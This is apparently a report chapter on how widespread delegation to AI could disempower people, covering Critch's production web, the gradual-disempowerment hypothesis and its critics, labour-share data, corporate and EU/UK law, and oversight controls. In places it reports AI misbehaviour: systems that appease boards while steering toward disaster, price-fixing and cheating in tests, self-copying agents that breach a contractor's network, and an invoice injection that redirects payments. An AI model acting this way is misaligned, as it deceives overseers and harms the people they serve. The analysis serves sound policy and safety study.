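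The code also covers accidents much better than dependence. It lists the loss of experienced staff as a risk, but its drills are for emergencies, and a mine could pass all of them without being able to haul any ore with manually driven trucks. A mine must report a truck that fails to stop when commanded, but not one that fails to start. This makes sense for a safety regulator because a stationary truck rarely hurts anyone. However, a mine could become unable to operate without its supplier's software and not have to report it.

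## Could many separate decisions to delegate become impossible to reverse?

A mine that has lost its truck drivers can hire some from another mine, and its customers can buy ore elsewhere in the meantime. Both are possible only because other firms made different choices. If nearly every mine, bank and wholesaler had handed its work to AI, few drivers would be left to hire, and the mine's customers and lenders would depend on AI systems too.

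Ordinary business decisions like these could add up to a loss of control that nobody can undo, according to two arguments. One is a story about a "production web" of automated companies, and the other is the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment. Neither scenario has happened, and neither involves an AI system that plots to seize power.

### A web of companies that nobody can stop

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) begins with a scenario in which software companies sell a "management assistant" that analyzes a firm's cash flow, messages and workflows and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff for them. Firms without it fall behind because those using it close deals faster, so the software soon replaces managers in nearly every industry, including some chief executives.

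The most automated companies then trade increasingly with one another. Some produce materials or electricity, some construct buildings, and others run robotic factories that can make almost anything. Together they can operate without buying anything from outside. One of them develops software that does engineers' work, including upgrading the management assistant. Within a few years, most of these companies employ no people.

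Few people mind, because the former workers get generous retirement packages and goods are very cheap. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the payment records they would need for an audit. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing" people. The courts can't help, since competition law focuses on harm to consumers and consumers are getting bargains. By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing the wrong goals, they depend on those companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

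Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, some banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries relax theirs or lose influence. By then, shutting the companies down would mean a civil war against them and everyone who relies on them. In the fastest version, people lose control within about two years.

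Every version of the scenario ends the same way because competition to produce more drives it, whichever firm takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker stops to look in a shop window, the others carry on, and the group can change leaders and still go to the same place. Fixing one company's AI would therefore not stop the process.

The retellings show that the outcome doesn't depend on one detail, but Critch wrote all of them using the same assumptions. He also doesn't explain in any detail how companies, which normally exist to make money for their owners, stop benefiting those owners.

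### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument that also covers governments and culture. It has six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence them explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because none of them can run without human work and thought.
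3. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where an economy or a state already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one area spreads to the others. A rich company can pay for lobbying that changes the law, and the new law can make it richer.
6. If all of them drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, possibly for good.

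Implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has to exercise it. A mining company needs miners who are healthy enough to work and can read a safety notice, so its owners have an interest in food supplies and schools, whatever they personally care about. The miners can also refuse an order they think is wrong. If machines replace the miners, the owners lose that interest and nobody is left to refuse. Explicit influence weakens too, because most people's spending depends on their wages.

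Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, though they may still live well. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get what they need to survive.

When people's share of the economy shrinks, they may be able to buy less of some things even if their income rises. For example, if an economy's output grows from 100 to 1,000 while people's share of it falls from 60% to 10%, their income rises from 60 to 100, so they can buy more of anything that AI makes cheaper. But if automated companies also want land, its price might rise tenfold along with output. If the price of a plot of farmland rises from 1 to 10, people who could have afforded 60 plots can now afford only ten.

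### What both arguments assume

Both arguments rest on four assumptions, and each could turn out to be false.

| Assumption | It would be false if |
|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all human work | Important jobs still need people |
| Competition punishes restraint | Firms and countries that keep people in charge can survive |
| Income and political influence depend on work | Owners and voters keep theirs without working |
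| People fail to coordinate | Governments or companies agree on limits in time |

The trials of AI-run businesses showed that AI can't yet do nearly all human work. But they are weak evidence about the next decade, because the models are improving quickly.

AI-run production can do without people only when no step anywhere in its supply chain still requires them. If AI handled 95% of the steps in making steel and people had to do the rest, no steel would leave the plant without them. Those workers could halt production by striking, and their pay might even rise.

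Competition can push firms to drop safeguards that they would all prefer to keep, as the game between two lenders showed. The pressure depends on how much of an advantage dropping them brings. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one keeps people in charge and grows by 2% a year. If the other grows by 3%, the cautious country's economy will be about a quarter smaller than its rival's after 30 years, which its voters might accept. If the rival grows by 7% instead, the cautious country's economy will be less than a quarter of its rival's size by then, and it may struggle to defend itself.

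In the discussion under Critch's post, one critic argued that looking after people would cost too little to matter. If an owner spends part of her income on people while other owners reinvest more, her share of the economy shrinks, but it may shrink slowly. If she reinvests 95% of her income while everyone else reinvests 99%, and all earn the same return, she still has about 69% of her original share after the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If she reinvests only half, she has about 1%. Once the economy is so rich that people's needs take up a small part of it, an owner can therefore provide for them and lose little of her share. Critch accepted this about the long run but worried that in the early years, companies that care only about growth might grow faster than others, which might then copy them.

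### If each company's AI serves its owners, why wouldn't they stop?

Critics also asked why an AI chief executive that served its owners wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading, since the owners need food and air like everyone else. They argued that the company could automate everything, trade with other automated companies and still pay its owners the profits. In their view, the AI systems in Critch's story are simply misaligned, and the remedy is to build systems that do what their owners want.

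Critch replied that an AI could follow its board's instructions and still bring about this outcome. At first the AI consults the board regularly, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to consult them less. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to slow down too, but they fail to agree, and antitrust law may discourage them from trying.

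The critics answered that an AI which keeps its board happy while leading it to disaster is a textbook case of misalignment. This part of the dispute is about what the word "misalignment" means. A more practical disagreement is about how much work it takes to check an AI's plans. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, companies can manage it and governments can require it. If it takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, companies will be tempted to skip it. The experiments with human reviewers suggest that checks involving little work miss a lot.

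Critch also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing. If an AI has a 99.99% chance of making the choice its board would want, the chance that it does so 10,000 times in a row is about 37%. The exceptions need not be disastrous if the board can find and reverse them, so this point also depends on how hard it is to check the AI's decisions.

Coordination might be easier than Critch fears because few people would have to agree. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, says that dozens of people control the small number of leading countries and AI companies. Aligned AI advisers would truthfully warn these people if they were about to lose power. These people would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power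 or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Critch was more pessimistic in 2021, giving at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct this century through a race in which two or more cultures progressively give up control of their technology. Both figures are personal judgements, and they aren't directly comparable because Critch's doesn't assume that anyone has solved alignment. Alignment remains unsolved in today's systems, as the price-fixing and cheating in tests of AI managers showed.

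Both views have historical precedents. The nuclear powers have avoided a nuclear war, which would have been sudden and obvious and would have killed their own leaders. They have done much less well at limiting climate change, which is slow and comes from activities that people benefit from. Gradual disempowerment would be more like climate change. Davidson sees an advantage in its slowness, because people could study the problem as it developed and respond to it then, though this would help only if they were still able to respond.

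### Would people resist?

Both arguments largely leave out organised resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for a scenario in which each change reinforces the next and almost nothing counteracts them. Jedlička thinks this treats people as onlookers, when disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked them to organise and resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are also highly skilled, which may help them organise.

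Countries will probably not all delegate in the same way either. Jedlička expects the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese government's tight control of its economy to produce different results from the looser approach in the United States. If so, a country that regretted its choices could learn from one that had chosen differently, and perhaps hire its experts. Critch's version with competing governments shows how this could fail, but only if the growth gap is large.

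This criticism suggests that a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win. The machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Jedlička also expects an "AI-loyalist" bloc of investors, employees and others whose livelihoods depend on AI companies. They would have money, political influence and a strong reason to oppose any attempt to take back control. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI would help the security services contain a revolt.

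### Owners and voters

People who stop earning wages could still receive income from capital they own. Davidson argues that if AI systems do all the work and earn nothing, all income will go to the human owners of capital. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among them might push those wages down to the cost of running them, since companies can quickly build more computers. Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

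This is a good objection to the claim that everyone loses power, but it does little to show that people who own no capital would keep theirs. They would depend on a government that no longer needed their work. Davidson accepts that this government would have less reason to look after them, and that power could end up with a few owners, executives and officials.

Millidge (2025), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that even the owners of capital would be safe. He disputes the idea that humanity could live as a "rentier class", contributing little and collecting most of the proceeds. He compares this class to the 18th-century aristocrats, who owned much of the land and dominated politics when industrialisation began, yet lost much of their relative power to people who ran new kinds of business.

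Shareholders could end up like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. Most shareholders today know very little about the companies they own but still receive their dividends. They can rely on auditors, courts, and rival managers who would like the chief executive's job. If AI systems filled all of these roles and shared the same faults, a shareholder might have no independent way to find out that a company was cheating her.

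The analogy is limited because many aristocrats had rivals with interests of their own, whereas an aligned AI would invest on its owner's behalf. Some people also question whether losing power this way would be bad. A comment under Millidge's essay suggests that peaceful disempowerment is less troubling if AI agents deserve control over the future, as human children do. Davidson suggests that an aligned AI could be less selfish and more competent than people, so those who hand decisions to it might gain more effective control over their situation.

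Voters are in a similar position to shareholders. Britain's monarchs kept the crown while Parliament took over their decisions, and voters could likewise keep elections while AI takes over the government's decisions. However, European monarchs often gave up power because of a revolution or the threat of one, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of control.

Davidson, trying to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, imagines a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. People gradually accept that AI systems spend some resources on goals of their own. Those who object use AI less, so they fall behind. This scenario explains how owners could lose out without a hostile AI, but it depends on AI systems staying somewhat misaligned and on people preferring not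 to hear about the misalignment.

### What workers' share of income shows

If AI were replacing human work across the economy, workers would probably receive a smaller share of income, and in the United States their share has fallen. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to a December report in the International Business Times. Kulveit and colleagues cite a labour share of roughly 60%, so workers might appear to have lost ten percentage points in under two years.

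Most of that gap may not come from a recent fall, because labour share figures don't all measure the same thing. The example below uses an invented economy with a total income of 100.

| Type of income | Amount |
|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits | 50 |
| Income of self-employed people | 10 |
| Profits, interest and rent | 17 |
| Allowance for wear and tear on buildings and machines | 16 |
| Taxes on production | 7 |

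The labour share of the same economy depends on how statisticians count income. Employees receive 50% of the total. A self-employed plumber also works for a living, so statisticians may count part of her income as pay. If they count 7 of the 10 units of self-employment income this way, the labour share is 57%. If they also leave out taxes on production, which go to neither workers nor owners, it is 57 out of 93, or 61%.

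There has also been a real decline. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses another measure, the share of output that workers receive as compensation. Fortune (2026) reports that this share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *US Workers' Share of Output Hits Record Low* reports that it was near 63% in the late 20th century. The article also gives about 54.1% for a measure that Federal Reserve economists use.

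The decline began long before companies used AI agents, and none of this shows that AI caused it. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune that the productivity gains behind the gap between pay and profits largely predate the AI boom.

Employees' share of gross domestic income can also fall for reasons unrelated to their work, because that income includes the rent homeowners would receive if they let out their homes. ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers Declining Share of Income* calculates that rental income rose 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose 68%. A housing shortage that raises rents can therefore reduce employees' share even if no employer buys AI.

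Other economists partly blame AI. S&P Global (2026) describes it as a leading contributor since the pandemic and quotes economists who point to heavy spending on data centres and to firms delaying hiring. Spending on data centres could raise the share that goes to shareholders even before AI replaces any workers. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare firms that adopted AI early with similar firms that didn't.

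Even clear proof that AI had reduced the labour share wouldn't show that people were losing control, because the labour share measures how income is divided, not who can change a decision. Workers' total income can also rise as their share falls. It would rise by a quarter if the economy grew by half while the labour share fell from 60% to 50%.

### What would make the loss permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes delegation from disempowerment. People who delegate decisions keep meaningful influence if they can still change the goals, replace the system or rewrite the rules. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose this influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that the loss is permanent, since a country that hasn't rebuilt its skills after ten years might do so in the eleventh. Anyone who claims that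 a loss is permanent has to explain what would keep blocking each way of regaining influence.

Lost skills are the most familiar obstacle. If the staff of a single mine or bank can no longer do the work manually, it can hire people who can, but this doesn't work if every firm needs them at once. For example, ten banks might each dismiss their credit analysts and plan to hire 100 if their AI system fails. Each plan looks sound by itself, but if only 300 experienced analysts remain in the country, at most three banks can carry it out.

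The other banks would have to wait. If each analyst can train one more every two years, there will be 600 after two years and 1,200 after four, which is enough for all ten banks. Losing most of the skilled people therefore causes a delay, and losing all of them causes a much longer one. A bank might survive four years of reduced business, but a country couldn't wait that long for food deliveries.

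*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models a similar decline in government. In the model, visible crises use up money and staff, experts leave, and officials rely more on AI. Below a certain level of skill, rebuilding costs more than any institution will pay. The simulated governments reach this point in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as ways to contest AI decisions. The model is speculative, and these estimates depend on how fast skills are assumed to decay, but it illustrates why a safeguard that needs skilled people may fail once those skills are gone.

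Even a firm that still has skilled staff may have no rival supplier to turn to. Firms can usually switch today, at some cost, but switching would become much harder if every potential rival also needed the dominant supplier's models, chips or electricity, as in the production web. Jedlička notes that this kind of lock-in often comes more from money already spent and the need to fit in with others than from better technology. American railways, for example, once used more than 20 incompatible track widths but moved to a common one after the Civil War, so even expensive physical equipment can change if enough people agree on the replacement.

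The law could also entrench delegation. A government might require hospitals or banks to use approved AI systems, or sign supply contracts that last for decades. If it let AI systems own property, or allowed companies without human owners, profits might no longer go to people, which would undercut Davidson's argument about capital. A later parliament can repeal an ordinary law, but constitutional rights and international treaties are harder to undo. People could still reverse them as long as they have the votes and someone enforces the result.

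Political dependence could stop people from using those votes. If 60% of a country's adults lived on payments funded by taxes on automated companies, they could legally elect a government that would shut the companies down, but they would lose their income if it did. A government could avoid this by replacing the companies one at a time, if it had another source of money and goods.

Each obstacle has a remedy, but another obstacle can block that remedy. Retraining needs public money, which a government may not have if its revenue depends on the companies it wants to replace. A new supplier needs skilled engineers and laws that let it compete. The loss of control would be permanent only if these obstacles kept blocking every way of regaining it in every country, and neither Critch nor Kulveit and colleagues have shown that they would.

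A loss of control can be very serious without being permanent. If a country needed 40 years to rebuild the skills and institutions it had given up, the loss would count as temporary, but many of the people who chose to delegate would die before it ended.

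## Who is legally in charge when an AI system decides?

Most large American companies are Delaware corporations, and none of them can put an AI system on its board. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* requires every director to be a natural person, which also rules out other companies. But the law lets others manage the company "under the direction of" the board, which in a large company may meet only a few times a year.

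Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* explains that a board may delegate almost all of its authority to committees of directors, and the board can leave daily business to executives and staff. An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't hold an office, but a company can use one to make decisions and is generally responsible for them. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly said that a passenger could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, a Canadian tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and made the airline pay compensation.

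Delaware's courts don't let a board give up its authority altogether, but they treat an informed decision to delegate as an ordinary business judgement, which they rarely second-guess. A contract that forbade the directors ever to overrule an AI system might give up too much authority. The board would probably stay within the law if it kept the right to overrule the system, even if it no longer knew enough to use that right.

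The limits can also change quickly when companies want them to. In 2024, Vice-Chancellor Laster struck down parts of a contract that required a bank's board to get its founder's approval for many important decisions. Within months, Delaware's legislature changed the law to allow such contracts with shareholders. The state's Supreme Court later reversed the ruling because the challenge had come too late.

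Directors also have a duty to monitor the company, which lawyers call the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. Directors breach it if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems, or if they knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) says that both kinds of breach require bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. A bank's directors might face a similar lawsuit if they let AI approve most of its loans and never asked how the loans were performing.

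The duty is harder to apply when AI also produces the warnings. Matera (2026) points out in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that a board can't consciously disregard a warning that never reaches it. Suppose three banks use the same flawed lending system. One board never asks about it. Another gets a monthly report, written by the system itself, that shows no problems. A third gets the same report but ignores a letter from an auditor who has found hundreds of bad loans. The board that never asked and the board that ignored the auditor could both be liable. The board that trusted the report probably wouldn't be, although it knew no more about the loans than the board that never asked.

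Matera thinks courts would look at the monitoring system and at what directors did once they had reason to doubt it. AI also leaves more detailed records of what a board could have known, which should help shareholders in some cases and directors in others, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2026). *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI by May 2026. Few Caremark claims of any kind reach trial. The $8 billion claim by Meta's shareholders that went to trial in July 2025 was perhaps the first against a public company's director to do so, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight*, and the parties settled on the second day.

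### A company with no people in it

The rule about human directors applies to corporations. A limited liability company (LLC) has owners, called members, but doesn't need a board. In 2014, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that someone could use this form to create a company with no people in it. The founder would set up an LLC as its only member, adopt an operating agreement that makes the company do whatever a particular program decides, give the company some money, and resign. The software still wouldn't be a legal person, but it would control a company that can own property, sign contracts and sue.

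The law seems to prevent an LLC from continuing indefinitely without members. Under the uniform act that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member, and in Delaware it generally has to close unless someone joins. Bayern answered that an operating agreement might override such a rule in some states. Two LLCs might also avoid it by each becoming the other's only member.

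Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, doubt that a court would accept a company without members, since legislators wrote these laws for businesses that people own. American banks also normally have to identify a person who controls a company before opening an account for it. These objections suggest that a memberless company would be legally doubtful, but they do much less to prevent a company whose one human member signs whatever the software produces. That company would already be legal, and from outside it would look like any other small business.

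### Giving AI agents a company of their own

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose making AI-run companies operate openly. They argue that nobody can be held responsible for an AI agent's act until someone works out which agent acted. In their example, a man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' agents, and together they connect him through a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI comes to his door, some of the agents no longer exist.

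The law would need to identify AI agents in two ways. "Thin" identity links each action to the people behind it, much as banks have to know their customers. "Thick" identity picks out the agents themselves, as lasting units with consistent goals, so that the law can penalize the one that misbehaved. Similarly, when a shop worker attacks a customer, a court can punish the worker as well as the shop. Arbel and colleagues think thin identity isn't enough, because an agent's owner may be bankrupt or abroad, and even a careful owner can't foresee or watch everything the agent does.

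One proposal is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The owner would give a managing agent a digital certificate, and no action would count as the company's without it. The manager could pass on limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100, and others could check these permissions in a public registry before dealing with an agent. A purchase above the limit would fail.

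The A-corp would also own the money and computing power that its agents need for almost any goal. A manager that shared control with an agent with different goals could lose those resources, so it would have a reason to choose and audit its subordinates carefully. A-corps that did this badly would tend to go bankrupt. Paying damages would leave the agents with fewer resources, which would give them a reason to obey the law even if they didn't otherwise care about it.

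Arbel and colleagues expect that registration would eventually have to be compulsory, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated car never chose to deal with the AI, and some customers would rather not know whom they are paying. The requirement could be limited to high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

Whether damages would deter an A-corp depends partly on how much it owns. If it has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of harm, the expected harm is $100,000, so spending $20,000 to remove the risk is well worth it. But an A-corp with only $50,000 can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $5,000 and it does better to take the risk. Ordinary companies can have the same problem, and compulsory insurance or a minimum amount of capital could reduce it. Deterrence also requires agents that plan consistently, and the agent that ran Andon Labs' shop lost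 track of its own attendance policy.

One objection to A-corps is that successful ones would keep accumulating wealth, which would speed up gradual disempowerment. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI will do a growing share of the work anyway, and that without A-corps the profits may well go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and distribute the money. People would also still have the vote, and could ban AI from critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only as it built up a record of trustworthy behaviour.

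This addresses inequality better than it addresses loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters would keep much influence once the economy no longer needed their work, and a government that depended on taxes from A-corps would be slow to close them. But a registry would show how much business is done by AI agents, which the surveys of firms can't. The human owners could also take out the profits or wind up the company, but only if they noticed a reason to.

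### European rules on particular decisions

A-corps are only a proposal. European law already regulates certain decisions, or soon will, whoever runs the company.

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The developer must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires the firm using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

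These requirements nearly describe effective control, but several concern what the software allows rather than what people can manage. A stop button meets one requirement even if nobody would know when to press it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on developers neglects other causes of the bias, such as the context people work in. A developer can warn a credit committee about the bias, but the bank decides whether the committee gets six minutes per file or 18 seconds. Awareness may not help much either, since planted errors misled physicians who had taken a course on judging AI output.

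None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for credit scoring and critical infrastructure, but the technical standards were late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. These dates don't depend on whether the standards are ready, so companies shouldn't count on another delay, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, so a lender that installs a credit model in November 2027 could use it for years without complying.

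The rules also cover less than their headings suggest. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists credit scoring as high-risk only when the borrower is a natural person, which excludes loans to companies. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but doesn't mention food or mining. The 2026 regulation narrowed "safety component" to exclude AI that only improves performance or automates a task. According to Mondaq's *IA Act banque et assurance*, draft guidelines from May 2026 would exclude tools that lenders use only to set prices.

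The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions made with the person's explicit consent and decisions necessary for a contract. In these two cases, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

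A December 2023 judgement by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a firm to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a loan applicant, whom the lender then refused. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without legal protection, since SCHUFA claimed not to decide and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court in effect considered who had real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, as well as who had the right to decide.

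In February 2025, the same court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data. That November, the European Commission proposed loosening the rules, which would let firms rely on the exception for contracts even when a person could have made the decision.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with looser rules, which took effect in February 2026. Firms no longer need consent or a contract to automate most decisions that significantly affect people, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Firms must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if asked. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

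A credit committee that approves everything in 18 seconds would probably fail that test, so its applicants would have these rights. But applicants contest refusals and have no reason to complain about a loan that the bank should have refused, so the bank learns little about the mistakes that could cost it most.

The EU rules apply very unevenly to the kinds of decisions that banks, shops and mines are handing over.

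| AI system's decision | Oversight rules of the AI Act | Article 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a person a loan | From 2 December 2027 | Yes, if no person is really involved |
| Refuse a company a loan | No | No |
| Hold back a bank's payment to another bank | No | No |
| Dismiss a shop worker | From 2 December 2027 | Yes, if no person is really involved |
| Shut a gas valve to prevent an explosion | From 2 December 2027 | No |
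| Brake a driverless mining truck | Separate machinery rules, due by 2 August 2028 | No |
| Order a supermarket's milk | No | No |

These laws protect individuals and physical safety. They don't require a company to keep control of its own business, so a wholesaler could hand all its ordering to an AI system that none of its staff understood.

### Personal responsibility in finance

Financial regulators go further by making named people answer for particular parts of a firm. Under the UK's senior managers regime, the FCA can penalise a manager if the firm breaks a rule in her area and she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

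The FCA published guidance on AI agents on 24 November 2026. A firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an agent whether the firm builds or buys it, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks those systems create, and what controls they need in real time and under stress. They should also consider whether to accept payments that a customer's agent instructs. Penalties for breaking existing rules can include fines, bans on individuals and prosecution, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

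An earlier case shows how personal responsibility can work when a bank relies on a supplier. In 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers had trouble using their accounts afterwards. In 2023, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he hadn't made sure TSB got enough assurance that its main supplier was ready.

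Abarca could have asked for better evidence before the move. It's less clear what a manager should ask for when an agent makes thousands of decisions a day and its supplier keeps changing the model. The Mills Review, which examined AI in retail finance for the FCA, concluded that the senior managers regime will come under increasing pressure as AI begins to act for firms and customers, according to Freshfields (2026). PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* asks whether human accountability can remain credible in these conditions, though the consultancy sells advice on such problems.

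In October 2026, the FCA reported that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The FCA wants firms to maintain meaningful human oversight, but it isn't proposing new rules.

### Liable but not in control

A law can make someone liable for an AI system without giving her more control over it. Suppose a bank makes its head of lending responsible for a system that handles 100,000 loan applications a year. She has four staff to check them, and the supplier updates the model every month. If the system fails, she will be liable for decisions she couldn't realistically have known about or changed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame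 as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

The main reply is that liability gives firms a reason to restore control. The head of lending can refuse the job unless she gets more staff and a say over updates, and the bank may agree because it could face a fine too. In the game between two lenders, a large enough charge made both keep human review.

The fine needed to deter a bank from giving up effective control of its AI system depends on how likely the bank is to be fined. Suppose that giving up control saves the bank £300,000 a year and raises the yearly chance of a serious failure from 1% to 5%. If the regulator fines the bank for half of such failures, a £2 million fine adds only £40,000 a year to its expected costs (0.04 × 0.5 × £2 million). The fine would have to exceed £15 million to make keeping control cheaper, unless the failure itself cost the bank a lot.

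What a manager must do to escape liability also matters. If "reasonable steps" come to mean written policies, training records and signed reviews, a bank can produce all of these and still be unable to stop a bad loan. If the bank had to pay for the harm whatever steps it had taken, it would have more reason to find out which controls work. But the same rule could punish a manager for something nobody could have prevented, so it suits firms better than individuals.

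Knight Capital's collapse is evidence against relying on incentives alone. The SEC fined the company $12 million, far less than its trading losses. Knight had strong financial reasons to keep control of its trading system, but its managers didn't know they had lost control until the market opened. Liability can also give people a reason to hide a fault, as the Post Office did when admitting one would have cast doubt on earlier convictions.

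Another approach is to make developers liable, since a bank can't retrain a model it rents. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Developer liability would leave a gap if it replaced the bank's liability, because the bank chooses what the model may do and how many people watch it.

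Liability works best while a firm can still change how it operates. A bank considering dismissing its credit analysts may keep them to avoid a fine, but one that dismissed them years ago may find it cheaper to pay the fine. If ten banks relied on the same flawed model, a regulator might also hesitate to fine them all during a crisis. The FCA's demand that firms show they understand their AI agents could take effect earlier, because a firm can fail to meet it before anything goes wrong. The guidance is less than two weeks old, and it isn't yet clear how much proof the FCA will ask for.

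## Which safeguards keep decisions with people?

A bank that has to show its regulator it understands its AI agents needs controls it can cite as evidence. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a list of such controls for banks, insurers and other financial firms, in draft on 10 June 2026 and in final form on 15 October. Four of its 12 practices cover how a firm governs AI as a whole, and the other eight cover how it chooses, tests and supervises particular systems, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

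In the draft, the FSB counts human oversight as meaningful only if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". This standard is close to effective control, and the credit committee with 18 seconds per file would fail the test. The FSB lists six common forms of oversight.

| Form | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | Health insurance claims |
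| Human on the loop | Step in from time to time or when necessary | A chatbot passes a frustrated customer to staff |
| AI in the loop | Respond to alerts from AI that helps them monitor | Automated warnings about a system's performance |
| Human in command | Decide how much the system may do and set its limits | Agents with a lot of autonomy |
| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the system | Trading algorithms |
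| Contestability | Reconsider a decision when a customer appeals | A refused loan |

A bank can use all six safeguards on the same agent. Being in command adds the least work for people as the agent's work grows, because a limit takes no longer to write for 10,000 payments than for ten. But the people who set the limits also have to find out what the agent does within them.

### Controls on a payment agent

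The FSB's draft recommends giving each AI agent its own documented identifier. If an agent that pays a bank's suppliers had no identifier, the bank's records might show only that the payments department sent £8,000, and staff wouldn't know which of 30 agents to stop.

An identifier also lets the bank attach permissions to the agent. Under the principle of "least privilege", agents and their sub-agents get only the access they need for their tasks. This agent has to read invoices and prepare payments, but it doesn't need to change a supplier's account number. If it could also change that number, a criminal who hid instructions in an invoice might get it to replace the number and then send the money. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* reports that security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance have warned that anyone who takes over an agent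 inherits its "excessive privileges".

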